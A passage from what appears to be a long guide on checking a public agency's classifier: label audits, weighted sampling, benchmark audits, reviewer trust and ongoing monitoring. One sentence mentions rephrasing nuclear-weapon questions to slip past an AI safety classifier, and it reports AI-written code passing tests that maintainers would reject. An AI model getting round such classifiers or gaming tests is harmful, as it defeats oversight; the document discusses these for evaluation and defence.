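The second row assumes that 30% of all 25,448 apparent false positives are reportable. The last two rows assume that the staff were right and that the model had marked about 299 of the 300 reports labelled reportable, as its overall miss rate of 0.3% suggests. If so, 61 in 299, or about 20%, of the agreed positives are wrong. The third row also assumes that 1 in 300 non-reportable labels is wrong and that the model marks those reports as reportable. Precision is therefore probably about 70%, and the error review moved the estimate four points in the wrong direction.

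The rate of 9 in 30 is doubtful. If it held for all the apparent false positives, about 7,600 non-reportable labels would be wrong, or 2.9% of the total, and the staff should have found about nine in their 300 instead of one. The most likely explanation is that Hands and colleagues took ten reports from each part of the test set without weighting them. Their precision figures imply that the three parts held roughly 2,100, 13,700 and 9,600 apparent false positives. The smallest part, reports linked to known cancer patients, supplied a third of the sample but only 8% of the apparent false positives. The weighted rate would be 7% if all nine reportable cases came from that part, and 48% if they all came from the largest. Hands and colleagues don't say how the nine were distributed, but the staff's single reversal fits a rate near the lower end.

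Their estimate of the share of reportable cases also needs to be weighted. They report that the share fell from 50% to 39.8% in the review, but it started at 50% because they drew equal numbers of cases with each label. In the whole test set, the share falls from 37% to about 30%.

The correction affects recall much less than precision. The model agreed with the label on about 270 of the 300 reports labelled non-reportable, and the staff found nothing reportable in any of them. At 95% confidence, the model and the labels could still share up to about 2,600 misses, which would put recall at about 98% instead of the reported 99.7%. The faulty labels therefore mostly affect the workload rather than the registry's main concern, which is not to miss a cancer. Staff who relied on the published precision would expect 14 of every 100 marked reports to be irrelevant, but the real number is probably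 closer to 30.

### Label audits of public benchmarks

Researchers who audit the test sets used to compare AI models have also found that checking only suspicious cases misses most of the faults. The audit of ImageNet in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* began with a program that compared each label with a model's predictions. It flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and online workers confirmed 2,916 errors, so about 6% of the labels seemed to be wrong. But experts found faulty labels on 16% of the unflagged images, which made up 89% of the set. This added 14 percentage points and brought the estimate to about 20%, which means the first stage had missed roughly 70% of the faulty labels.

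The corrections also affected some models more than others. On the images whose labels the workers had corrected, the model that ranked first of 34 under the original labels fell to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned the labels' systematic mistakes. But the candidate corrections were predictions by a related model, ResNet-50, which rose to second place, so part of the reversal may come from using that model to find the errors. The rankings hardly changed on the whole corrected test set.

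An agency can face the same problem when it compares two models. If the officer resolves only the first model's disputes and the team corrects those labels, the first model gains from every correction. The second model may have been right about other faulty labels, but these still count against it because nobody has checked them. To compare the models fairly, the agency needs a sample that doesn't depend on either model's errors, or one that covers every combination of their outputs.

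The most thorough recent audit, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), checked all 400,000 scanned pages in a collection from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Researchers use the collection to test programs that sort documents into 16 types. Seven student volunteers spent about two years reading every page, and the project lead reviewed those they rejected or were unsure about. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabelled pages fitted none of the 16 types. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters, which were often confused with memos.

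The best published model matches the labels on 98.8% of test pages, so an error review of that model would cover the other 1.2%. Assuming labels are wrong about as often on the test pages as on the rest, nearly nine-tenths of the wrong test labels would be on pages where the model and label agree, even if every label in the review were wrong.

A classifier can learn mistakes from the labels it is trained on. The collection contains 494 pages with a notice that the image is not available, and 375 of them are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all 45 classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements. Of those pages, 43 were labeled "advertisement", so the classifiers got credit for a wrong answer. The other 11 had a different label, and an error review would probably have found that both the classifier and the label were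 wrong. A form that only lets reviewers choose which of the two was right can't record that result.

Automatic searches for faulty labels also worked poorly on this collection. Most of them flag labels to which a model assigns a low probability. That helps when faults are rare and random, but when the same fault occurs thousands of times, the model learns it as a rule and assigns the wrong label a high probability.

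Larson and Leach had earlier estimated the error rate at 8.1% by reading a sample of 1,000 pages of each type. The full reading gave 9.0% on the same basis, a larger difference than chance would explain. They suggest that people who read a whole category see more borderline pages and notice patterns that a sample doesn't reveal, such as press releases filed under two different types. Even a careful four-group estimate may therefore somewhat overstate the labels' accuracy.

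### Auditing the failures and the passes

The automatic tests in programming benchmarks can fail a working solution or pass a defective one. Reviewers who examine only the failed solutions will find only the first kind of error.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a review. OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of these tasks faulty. Some tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features missing from the task description.

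These faults make models look worse than they are. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and correcting for them would raise every model's score. But OpenAI chose the audited tasks because models had failed them, so the audit can't show how often the tests accept bad work.

METR examined the passes and found that the maintainers in its study would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after it adjusted for their strictness. Such passes make models look better than they are. METR's and OpenAI's findings can't simply be added together, because the maintainers applied a higher standard than whether the code works, and the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. Still, correcting the scores with OpenAI's findings alone would have raised them, although the evidence on passes suggested they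 were too high. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of correcting them, partly because models had also seen some of the answers in training.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI said it aimed to check successes as well as failures. An automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of these, forming their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks faulty, or 34% of the benchmark. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault they chose most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. AI agents that reviewed the same tasks under a researcher's supervision put that figure at 4.1%.

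OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers did not review the 445 unflagged tasks, so the true share could be higher. Reviewing a random sample of even 50 of them would have given a rough estimate of how many broken tasks the filter missed.

### How to report the result

The agency should first publish the original two-by-two table, with the labels unchanged, and explain where the labels came from. It should describe the 85% figure as agreement with those labels. Readers can then compare the result with earlier tests and recalculate every later figure.

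The officer's findings should go in a separate table like the one above, showing how many records each group contains, how many the officer read and how many the officer found positive. The FDA also asks for the number of cases planned, tested and left out, and for unclear results to be listed separately. The agency should also report whether the officer judged the records blind, which version of the definition applied and how often a second officer disagreed.

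Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, kept these two parts separate. They compared a rapid DNA test for joint infections with laboratory cultures on 1,544 samples. Further DNA tests supported the new test in 76 of 79 apparent false positives, but in only 2 of 20 apparent false negatives. They listed these results in a separate table and left the published accuracy figures unchanged, even though the corrections would have improved them. Readers can see that most of the apparent false positives were probably real infections that the cultures had missed, and can take into account that the further tests used the same kind of technology as the new test and might share its mistakes.

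The weighted four-group estimate comes last, with its range and assumptions. For the agency, a short statement would be enough:

The model found 255 of the 300 records we had labeled positive (85%). An officer then judged 200 random records blind, including some on which the model and our label agreed. After weighting the results, we estimate that the model finds about 80% of real positives (range 63% to 87%). Most of the uncertainty comes from the 2 positives the officer found among 100 records that the model and our labels had both marked negative.

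If the officer has read only disputed records, the agency has no weighted estimate to report. It can publish the original table and state how many disputed labels the officer overturned, but it should leave out the 90%. If somebody insists on a corrected figure, the agency can give the 90% as an upper limit and say that nobody checked the other 1,895 records.

The officer's corrections are still useful for repairing the agency's files and training models. When Larson and Leach retrained a leading model on the corrected labels, its accuracy on 1,002 pages from other sources rose from 83.7% to 97.2%. The agency should keep the old labels beside the new ones so it can reproduce the original table.

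## How far acceptance justifies confidence in the model

The agency's model failed its review because it missed about 20% of real positives. Suppose the developers build a better one, and a new four-group sample suggests that it misses 5% of real positives and that 20% of the records it marks are false positives. The director accepts it under the agency's rule, and staff stop sorting records by hand. Their trust in the model will depend partly on that sample and partly on things that have little to do with accuracy, such as which mistakes they happened to see.

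### How seeing mistakes changes trust

People often lose confidence in a model once they have watched it fail, even if it does better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 participants. In the first, participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions and each student's actual result. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide a cash bonus.

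The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and nearly twice as large in a task about airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model and a human perform, 610 saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the human's larger errors did not reliably lower confidence in the human. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own, so Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to the model may be stronger in people whom it could replace, and reviewing officers are often among them.

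In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that mistakes even a novice would confidently recognise put people off more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. This held for both a predictive model and a language model. Participants avoided another person after a blatant mistake in much the same way, so part of the aversion may not be specific to machines.

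People may also react too weakly to the number of mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own skill too. Whether the failures were on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

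Given these findings, an ordinary error review is a poor basis for trusting the model. The agency's officer read 40 disputed records and none of the 1,895 on which the model and the label agreed. An officer could lose confidence in a model that rarely fails after seeing one absurd mistake, or think well of a model that fails often after seeing 20 subtle ones. A four-group sample is fairer because it includes routine records that the model handled correctly.

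Research suggests that public officials trust AI selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *‘Just like I thought’* that officials who deal directly with the public trust an AI's recommendations if these confirm their own professional judgement. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied word-for-word transcripts of American caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. So even a director who knows that a model is accurate overall doesn't know which of its outputs staff will act on.

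### Confidence from evidence and from taking part

Some of the confidence that follows a review comes from taking part in it rather than from its results. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A reviewing officer has similar influence when correcting labels, rewording the definition and suggesting exceptions. This may help a model win acceptance, whether it is good or bad. The officer in the agency's first review also sided with the model on 14 disputed records, and might have come to think of it as reliable.

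If the head of the specialist unit approves the model after reading only 40 disputed records, the approval provides no more evidence about the model than those records do. Other staff who see the approval will still assume that the unit head had good grounds for it.

One test of the officer's confidence is whether it would be lower if the sample had come out worse. The officer could write down, before and after the review, what share of real positives the model is likely to miss, and name the findings that changed the estimate. Suppose the estimate falls from 15% to 5% because most of the mistakes seemed understandable. The director should disregard the change, because how understandable the mistakes are doesn't affect how many there are.

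### What a small review can still find

Twenty records are too few to measure a low error rate, but reviewing them often reveals a recurring cause of errors. Even one or two can reveal a gap in the written definition.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used a model to answer 27 set questions about police accounts of road crashes in Texas, such as whether a driver had been drinking. When they examined its errors, they found that it was also counting police chases as aggression. Their written definition had not excluded chases, so they added a line excluding them. Walia and colleagues similarly used their tests to show that California's redaction rule left out locations.

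Under the agency's rule, a single critical miss fails the model, even in a small sample, because reading more records would not undo the miss. The officer may also know things that aren't in the labels, such as that one office copies last year's notes into new files.

### When the review is a formality

An agency can point to a human check without knowing whether it works. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested such a check in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* by giving education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and measuring how the experts revised the score. One of the researchers said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

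The agency could run a similar test on its own review by planting ten wrong outputs among those the officer sees after judging the records blind. If the officer accepts four of them, the director should not put much weight on the officer's approval.

A weak review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. Suppose the agency has already signed the contract and fixed the launch date when the officer receives 40 disputed records. The officer approves the model. A year later the model misses a family that then loses its home, and an inquiry finds the officer's signature. The officer did not choose the model, the cut-off or the number of cases, and could not have learned from those 40 records how often the model misses such families. But the people who made those choices can reply that an expert approved them.

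The officer should therefore sign only a statement of what they read and found, and the director should sign the decision to use the model. The agency should also decide in advance what happens if the officer's findings are bad, because the review wastes the officer's time if the launch would go ahead anyway.

### A different place or a later year

Acceptance applies only to records like those in the sample. Before the Kentucky Cancer Registry built its own classifier, it used one that developers had trained on pathology reports from Seattle, where the classifier was 98.6% accurate. According to Hands and colleagues, this classifier marked 18% of the non-reportable reports in Kentucky's test set as reportable. Among the non-reportable reports that people had labelled, it marked 82% as reportable. Its overall accuracy in Kentucky works out at about 88%. It still found 99% of the reportable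 reports, so using it in Kentucky mainly meant extra work for the registry staff.

Neither false-positive rate describes the ordinary flow of reports. The 18% rate is probably too low because about half of the test set consisted of reports that the Seattle model had already rejected, and it could hardly go wrong on those. The 82% rate is probably too high because the reports that people had labelled had all first passed an automatic filter, either the Seattle model or an older program. The non-reportable ones among them were the kind that a program easily mistakes for cancer.

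The registry's own model, trained on Kentucky reports, reduced the two rates to 10% and 29%. Hands and colleagues attribute the improvement to local wording and formats. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the habits of the people who labelled Kentucky's reports. Officials in Seattle might not have foreseen the problem in Kentucky even if they had read all of the first model's mistakes in Seattle, because none of those reports came from Kentucky.

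Records from the same place also change over time. In Texas, 8.2% of crash records had an empty narrative in 2017, and none did in 2025. In Kentucky, the share of reports that are reportable shifts as laboratories join or leave the reporting system, and it shifted when the registry changed its filter in November 2023. A model can become less accurate after such a change even if nobody has modified it.

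### Small groups

Suppose 5% of the agency's real positives concern families who spoke to a caseworker through an interpreter. A random sample of 20 real positives has a 36% chance of containing no such family. The model could miss half of the positives in this group and just under 8% of the rest, and still miss only 10% overall, which is within the agency's limit.

The officer would have to read 59 real positives to be 95% sure of including even one of these families, and would learn very little from one case. Drawing a separate sample from the group is better. If the officer read 29 of its real positives and the model had missed none, the agency could be confident that the group's miss rate was no higher than 10%.

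An error review is more useful here than a random sample of the same size because the false negatives are concentrated in the affected group. In this example, the group contains 5% of the positives but 25% of the false negatives, so about 5 of 20 false negatives would come from it. The officer will notice the pattern only if the labels for these families are mostly right and the form records whether the family used an interpreter.

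Among reports linked to known cancer patients, Kentucky's model missed about 1 in 10,000 breast cancer reports and 5 in 10,000 lung cancer reports. Its miss rates were highest for rare cancers, such as those of the tongue, mouth and gum.

An average over several categories can hide equally large differences. Rafe and Das measured a precision of 90% across 16 yes-or-no questions about Texas crashes, but it was only 42% for wrong-way driving and 29% for people not wearing a seat belt.

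### Rare, severe failures

The lower the failure rate an agency will tolerate, the more records it must read to rule out a higher one. At low rates, halving the tolerated rate doubles the required sample. The table applies the zero-failure formula to critical misses, assuming that 15% of records are real positives and that the officer needs ten minutes for each record.

| Critical misses tolerated, as a share of real positives | Real positives to read, with no critical miss | Random records needed to find them | Officer's time |
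|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 390 | 65 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 2,000 | 330 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 4,000 | 660 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20,000 | 3,300 hours |

The agency receives 20,000 records a year, so the last row would require an entire year's records. Nobody will do that, so the agency needs other protection against the rarest and worst failures. It could send every record that mentions a weapon or suicide to a specialist, whatever the model's output. The officer could also invent 50 records of the most dangerous situations and check that the model marks them all. One unmarked record would be reason enough to stop, but the test would not give a failure rate because the cases are invented.

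### Repairs tested on the same cases

A repaired model needs new test cases, because the developers will have worked on the mistakes in the old ones.

Chance alone can produce a large improvement on the old cases. Suppose the developers write ten new versions of the instructions, and every version still misses 15% of real positives. They test each one on the same 50 positives and keep the best. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best one will miss about 4 of the 50 on average, or 8%. A single version has a 22% chance of getting within the 10% limit by luck, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 92%.

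Rafe and Das measured this effect on real data. They had people label 400 crash narratives, which gave 2,416 usable judgements. They then calculated the share of flagged answers that staff would have to check by hand for at least 90% of the unchecked ones to be right. The share was 0.0% when they chose the threshold and measured the result on the same judgements, and 0.8% when they chose it on half of the narratives and measured it on the other half. For alcohol alone, the share rose from 3.9% to 5.1%. These differences are small, and for seat belts and medical emergencies the share fell, so the size of the bias is hard to predict.

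The results are least reliable when positives are scarce. A different cut-off seemed to raise the F1 score of the seat-belt question from 0.45 to 0.87, but the labels contained only five positives for that question. Rafe and Das dismissed the gain as noise and kept the original cut-off. They also decided against rewording their weakest questions, because testing the new wording on the same labels would have been circular.

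Old cases are still useful for checking a repair. After Rafe and Das excluded police chases from the aggression question, they ran the model again on the same 2,000 narratives. Of the 13 that mentioned a chase, the model now marked one as aggression instead of four, and at least 99.75% of its answers to each of the other yes-or-no questions stayed the same. This showed that the repair had worked without breaking anything else. They would have needed new cases to find out how often the new version was right.

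### New versions and new instructions

Along with the model, the agency accepted the instructions, the cut-off and the software that prepares the text. A change in any of these can change the output.

In Kentucky, Hands and colleagues reran the Seattle model on about 209,000 reports that it had earlier rejected, and it marked 1.8% of them, or nearly 3,800, as reportable. The model was the same, but routine software updates and changes in the laboratories' data format had altered the text that the registry extracted from each report.

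Replacing one language model with another can have much larger effects. Rafe and Das gave two general-purpose models the same narratives and definitions. Claude Fable 5.1 found 98% of the positives, while GPT-5.6 Sol found 81% and was weak on questions that Claude Fable 5.1 handled well. An agency that changes its model therefore can't assume it knows the new one's weaknesses.

Relins and Birks refined their instructions by correcting the mistakes that one model made on one set of police logs. They warn that the mistakes may differ with another model or another force's logs, and they recommend treating the instructions as a starting point.

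A company that hosts a model may also update it without telling its customers. Rafe and Das requested a fixed version and stored the version name that the service returned with every answer, so they could detect a change.

### People who adapt to the classifier

Caseworkers will soon learn what the model marks. If they find that the word "eviction" brings a specialist within a week, some will add it to the records of families who only have a difficult landlord. The agency's new model marks about 3,560 records a year, of which 710 are false positives. If caseworkers' wording added another 1,000 false positives a year, the total would exceed the limit of 4,000, and the share of false positives would rise from 20% to 38%. The officer could not have seen this in the review, because caseworkers had no reason to change their wording before the agency adopted the model.

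Someone who wants help with a nuclear weapon can keep rephrasing a question to try to get it past Anthropic's classifier. A test set of straightforward questions shows little about how well the classifier resists such attempts.

A classifier also affects which records an institution later uses to train the next classifier. Kentucky's new model learned from reports that had passed the earlier filters, because nobody had checked the ones the Seattle model rejected. If the filters regularly rejected some type of cancer report, the new model had few examples of it to learn from.

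### Checks after acceptance

Because of these changes, the agency has to keep sampling for as long as it uses the model. It should start by writing down exactly what it accepted: the model's version name, the instructions, the cut-off, the text-preparation software, the written definition and the offices covered. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a rise in errors came from a change in the system or in the families' circumstances.

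The most important routine check is a standing sample of rejected records, since nobody would otherwise see most of the misses.

An automatic check can cover more records than an officer can. Walia and colleagues would have had to repeat a human review every time they changed their redaction tool, so they used a more capable language model to search the output for missed names. That model might miss the same names as the tool, so they had people label a small random sample and used those labels to correct the estimate.

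### A monthly plan for the agency

| Each month | Who does it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Count the records received and marked in each office, and check the version name | Clerk | A change in the records or the model |
| Note whether each marked record really needed follow-up (about 300 records) | Specialists | A rise in false positives |
| Judge 110 random rejected records blind, mixed with 20 marked ones (about 22 hours) | Reviewing officer | A rise in misses |
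| Re-read every rejected record that the officer calls positive | Second officer | The first officer's own mistakes |

A rise in false positives is easy to notice. If their share went from 20% to 30%, the specialists would find about 90 in a month instead of 60.

A rise in misses takes much longer to detect. The agency receives about 1,670 records a month, including 250 real positives. The model misses 5% of these, or 12 to 13 a month, which end up among roughly 1,370 rejected records. The officer's 110 records will contain one miss on average, or two on average if the miss rate doubles to 10%. One month's result can't distinguish the two rates, because even at 5% the officer's records would contain two or more misses in about one month in four.

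The agency therefore adds up the misses from the last 12 months. An unchanged model would produce 12 on average and 19 or more 4% of the time, so the agency begins a new review when the total reaches 19. The table shows how the total changes when the miss rate doubles. The probabilities are from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.

| Months since the miss rate doubled | Average 12-month total | Chance that the total is 19 or more |
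|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4% |
| 3 | 15 | 18% |
| 6 | 18 | 44% |
| 7 | 19 | 53% |
| 12 | 24 | 87% |

The agency would need about seven months to have an even chance of noticing. By then, the model would have missed almost 90 more real positives than at the old rate. The number of marked records would fall only from about 297 a month to 284, which is well within normal variation, so the agency could not rely on it to detect the problem.

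If the officer read 330 rejected records a month, the agency could use a four-month total and have the same 87% chance. This would take 55 hours a month, not counting time spent on the marked records.

Reading more of the records where misses are common would take less work. In the agency's earlier stratified sample, the records just below the cut-off made up 5% of the rejected pile but contained about 35% of the estimated misses. If the new model's misses follow the same pattern, the officer could read all 70 or so of these records each month and find about four misses instead of one. After three months, the agency would notice a doubling of misses about nine times in ten, provided that misses had also doubled just below the cut-off. The officer's other 40 records should come from the rest of the pile, because the model may give a new kind of case a very low score.

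Some events should lead to action without waiting for the totals.

| Event | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| New model version, instructions, cut-off or text-preparation software | Runs the old cases again to look for damage, then reviews new cases before staff use the change |
| New office or new type of record | Sorts these records by hand until the model has passed a four-group sample of them |
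| Change in the law or the agency's manual | Rewrites the definition and repeats the review |
| 19 misses in 12 months, or more than 30% false positives in one month | Begins a new review |
| One critical miss, however it came to light | Tells the director within a day, and has staff read similar records by hand until the developers find the cause |
| A year since the last full review | Begins a new review |

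The director should also decide at acceptance whether staff may keep using the model during a new review, since that is harder to judge calmly once something has gone wrong. The agency needs to keep some staff in practice at sorting records by hand. If nobody can do the work without the model, the director will find it very hard to stop using it, even if the officer reports many misses.
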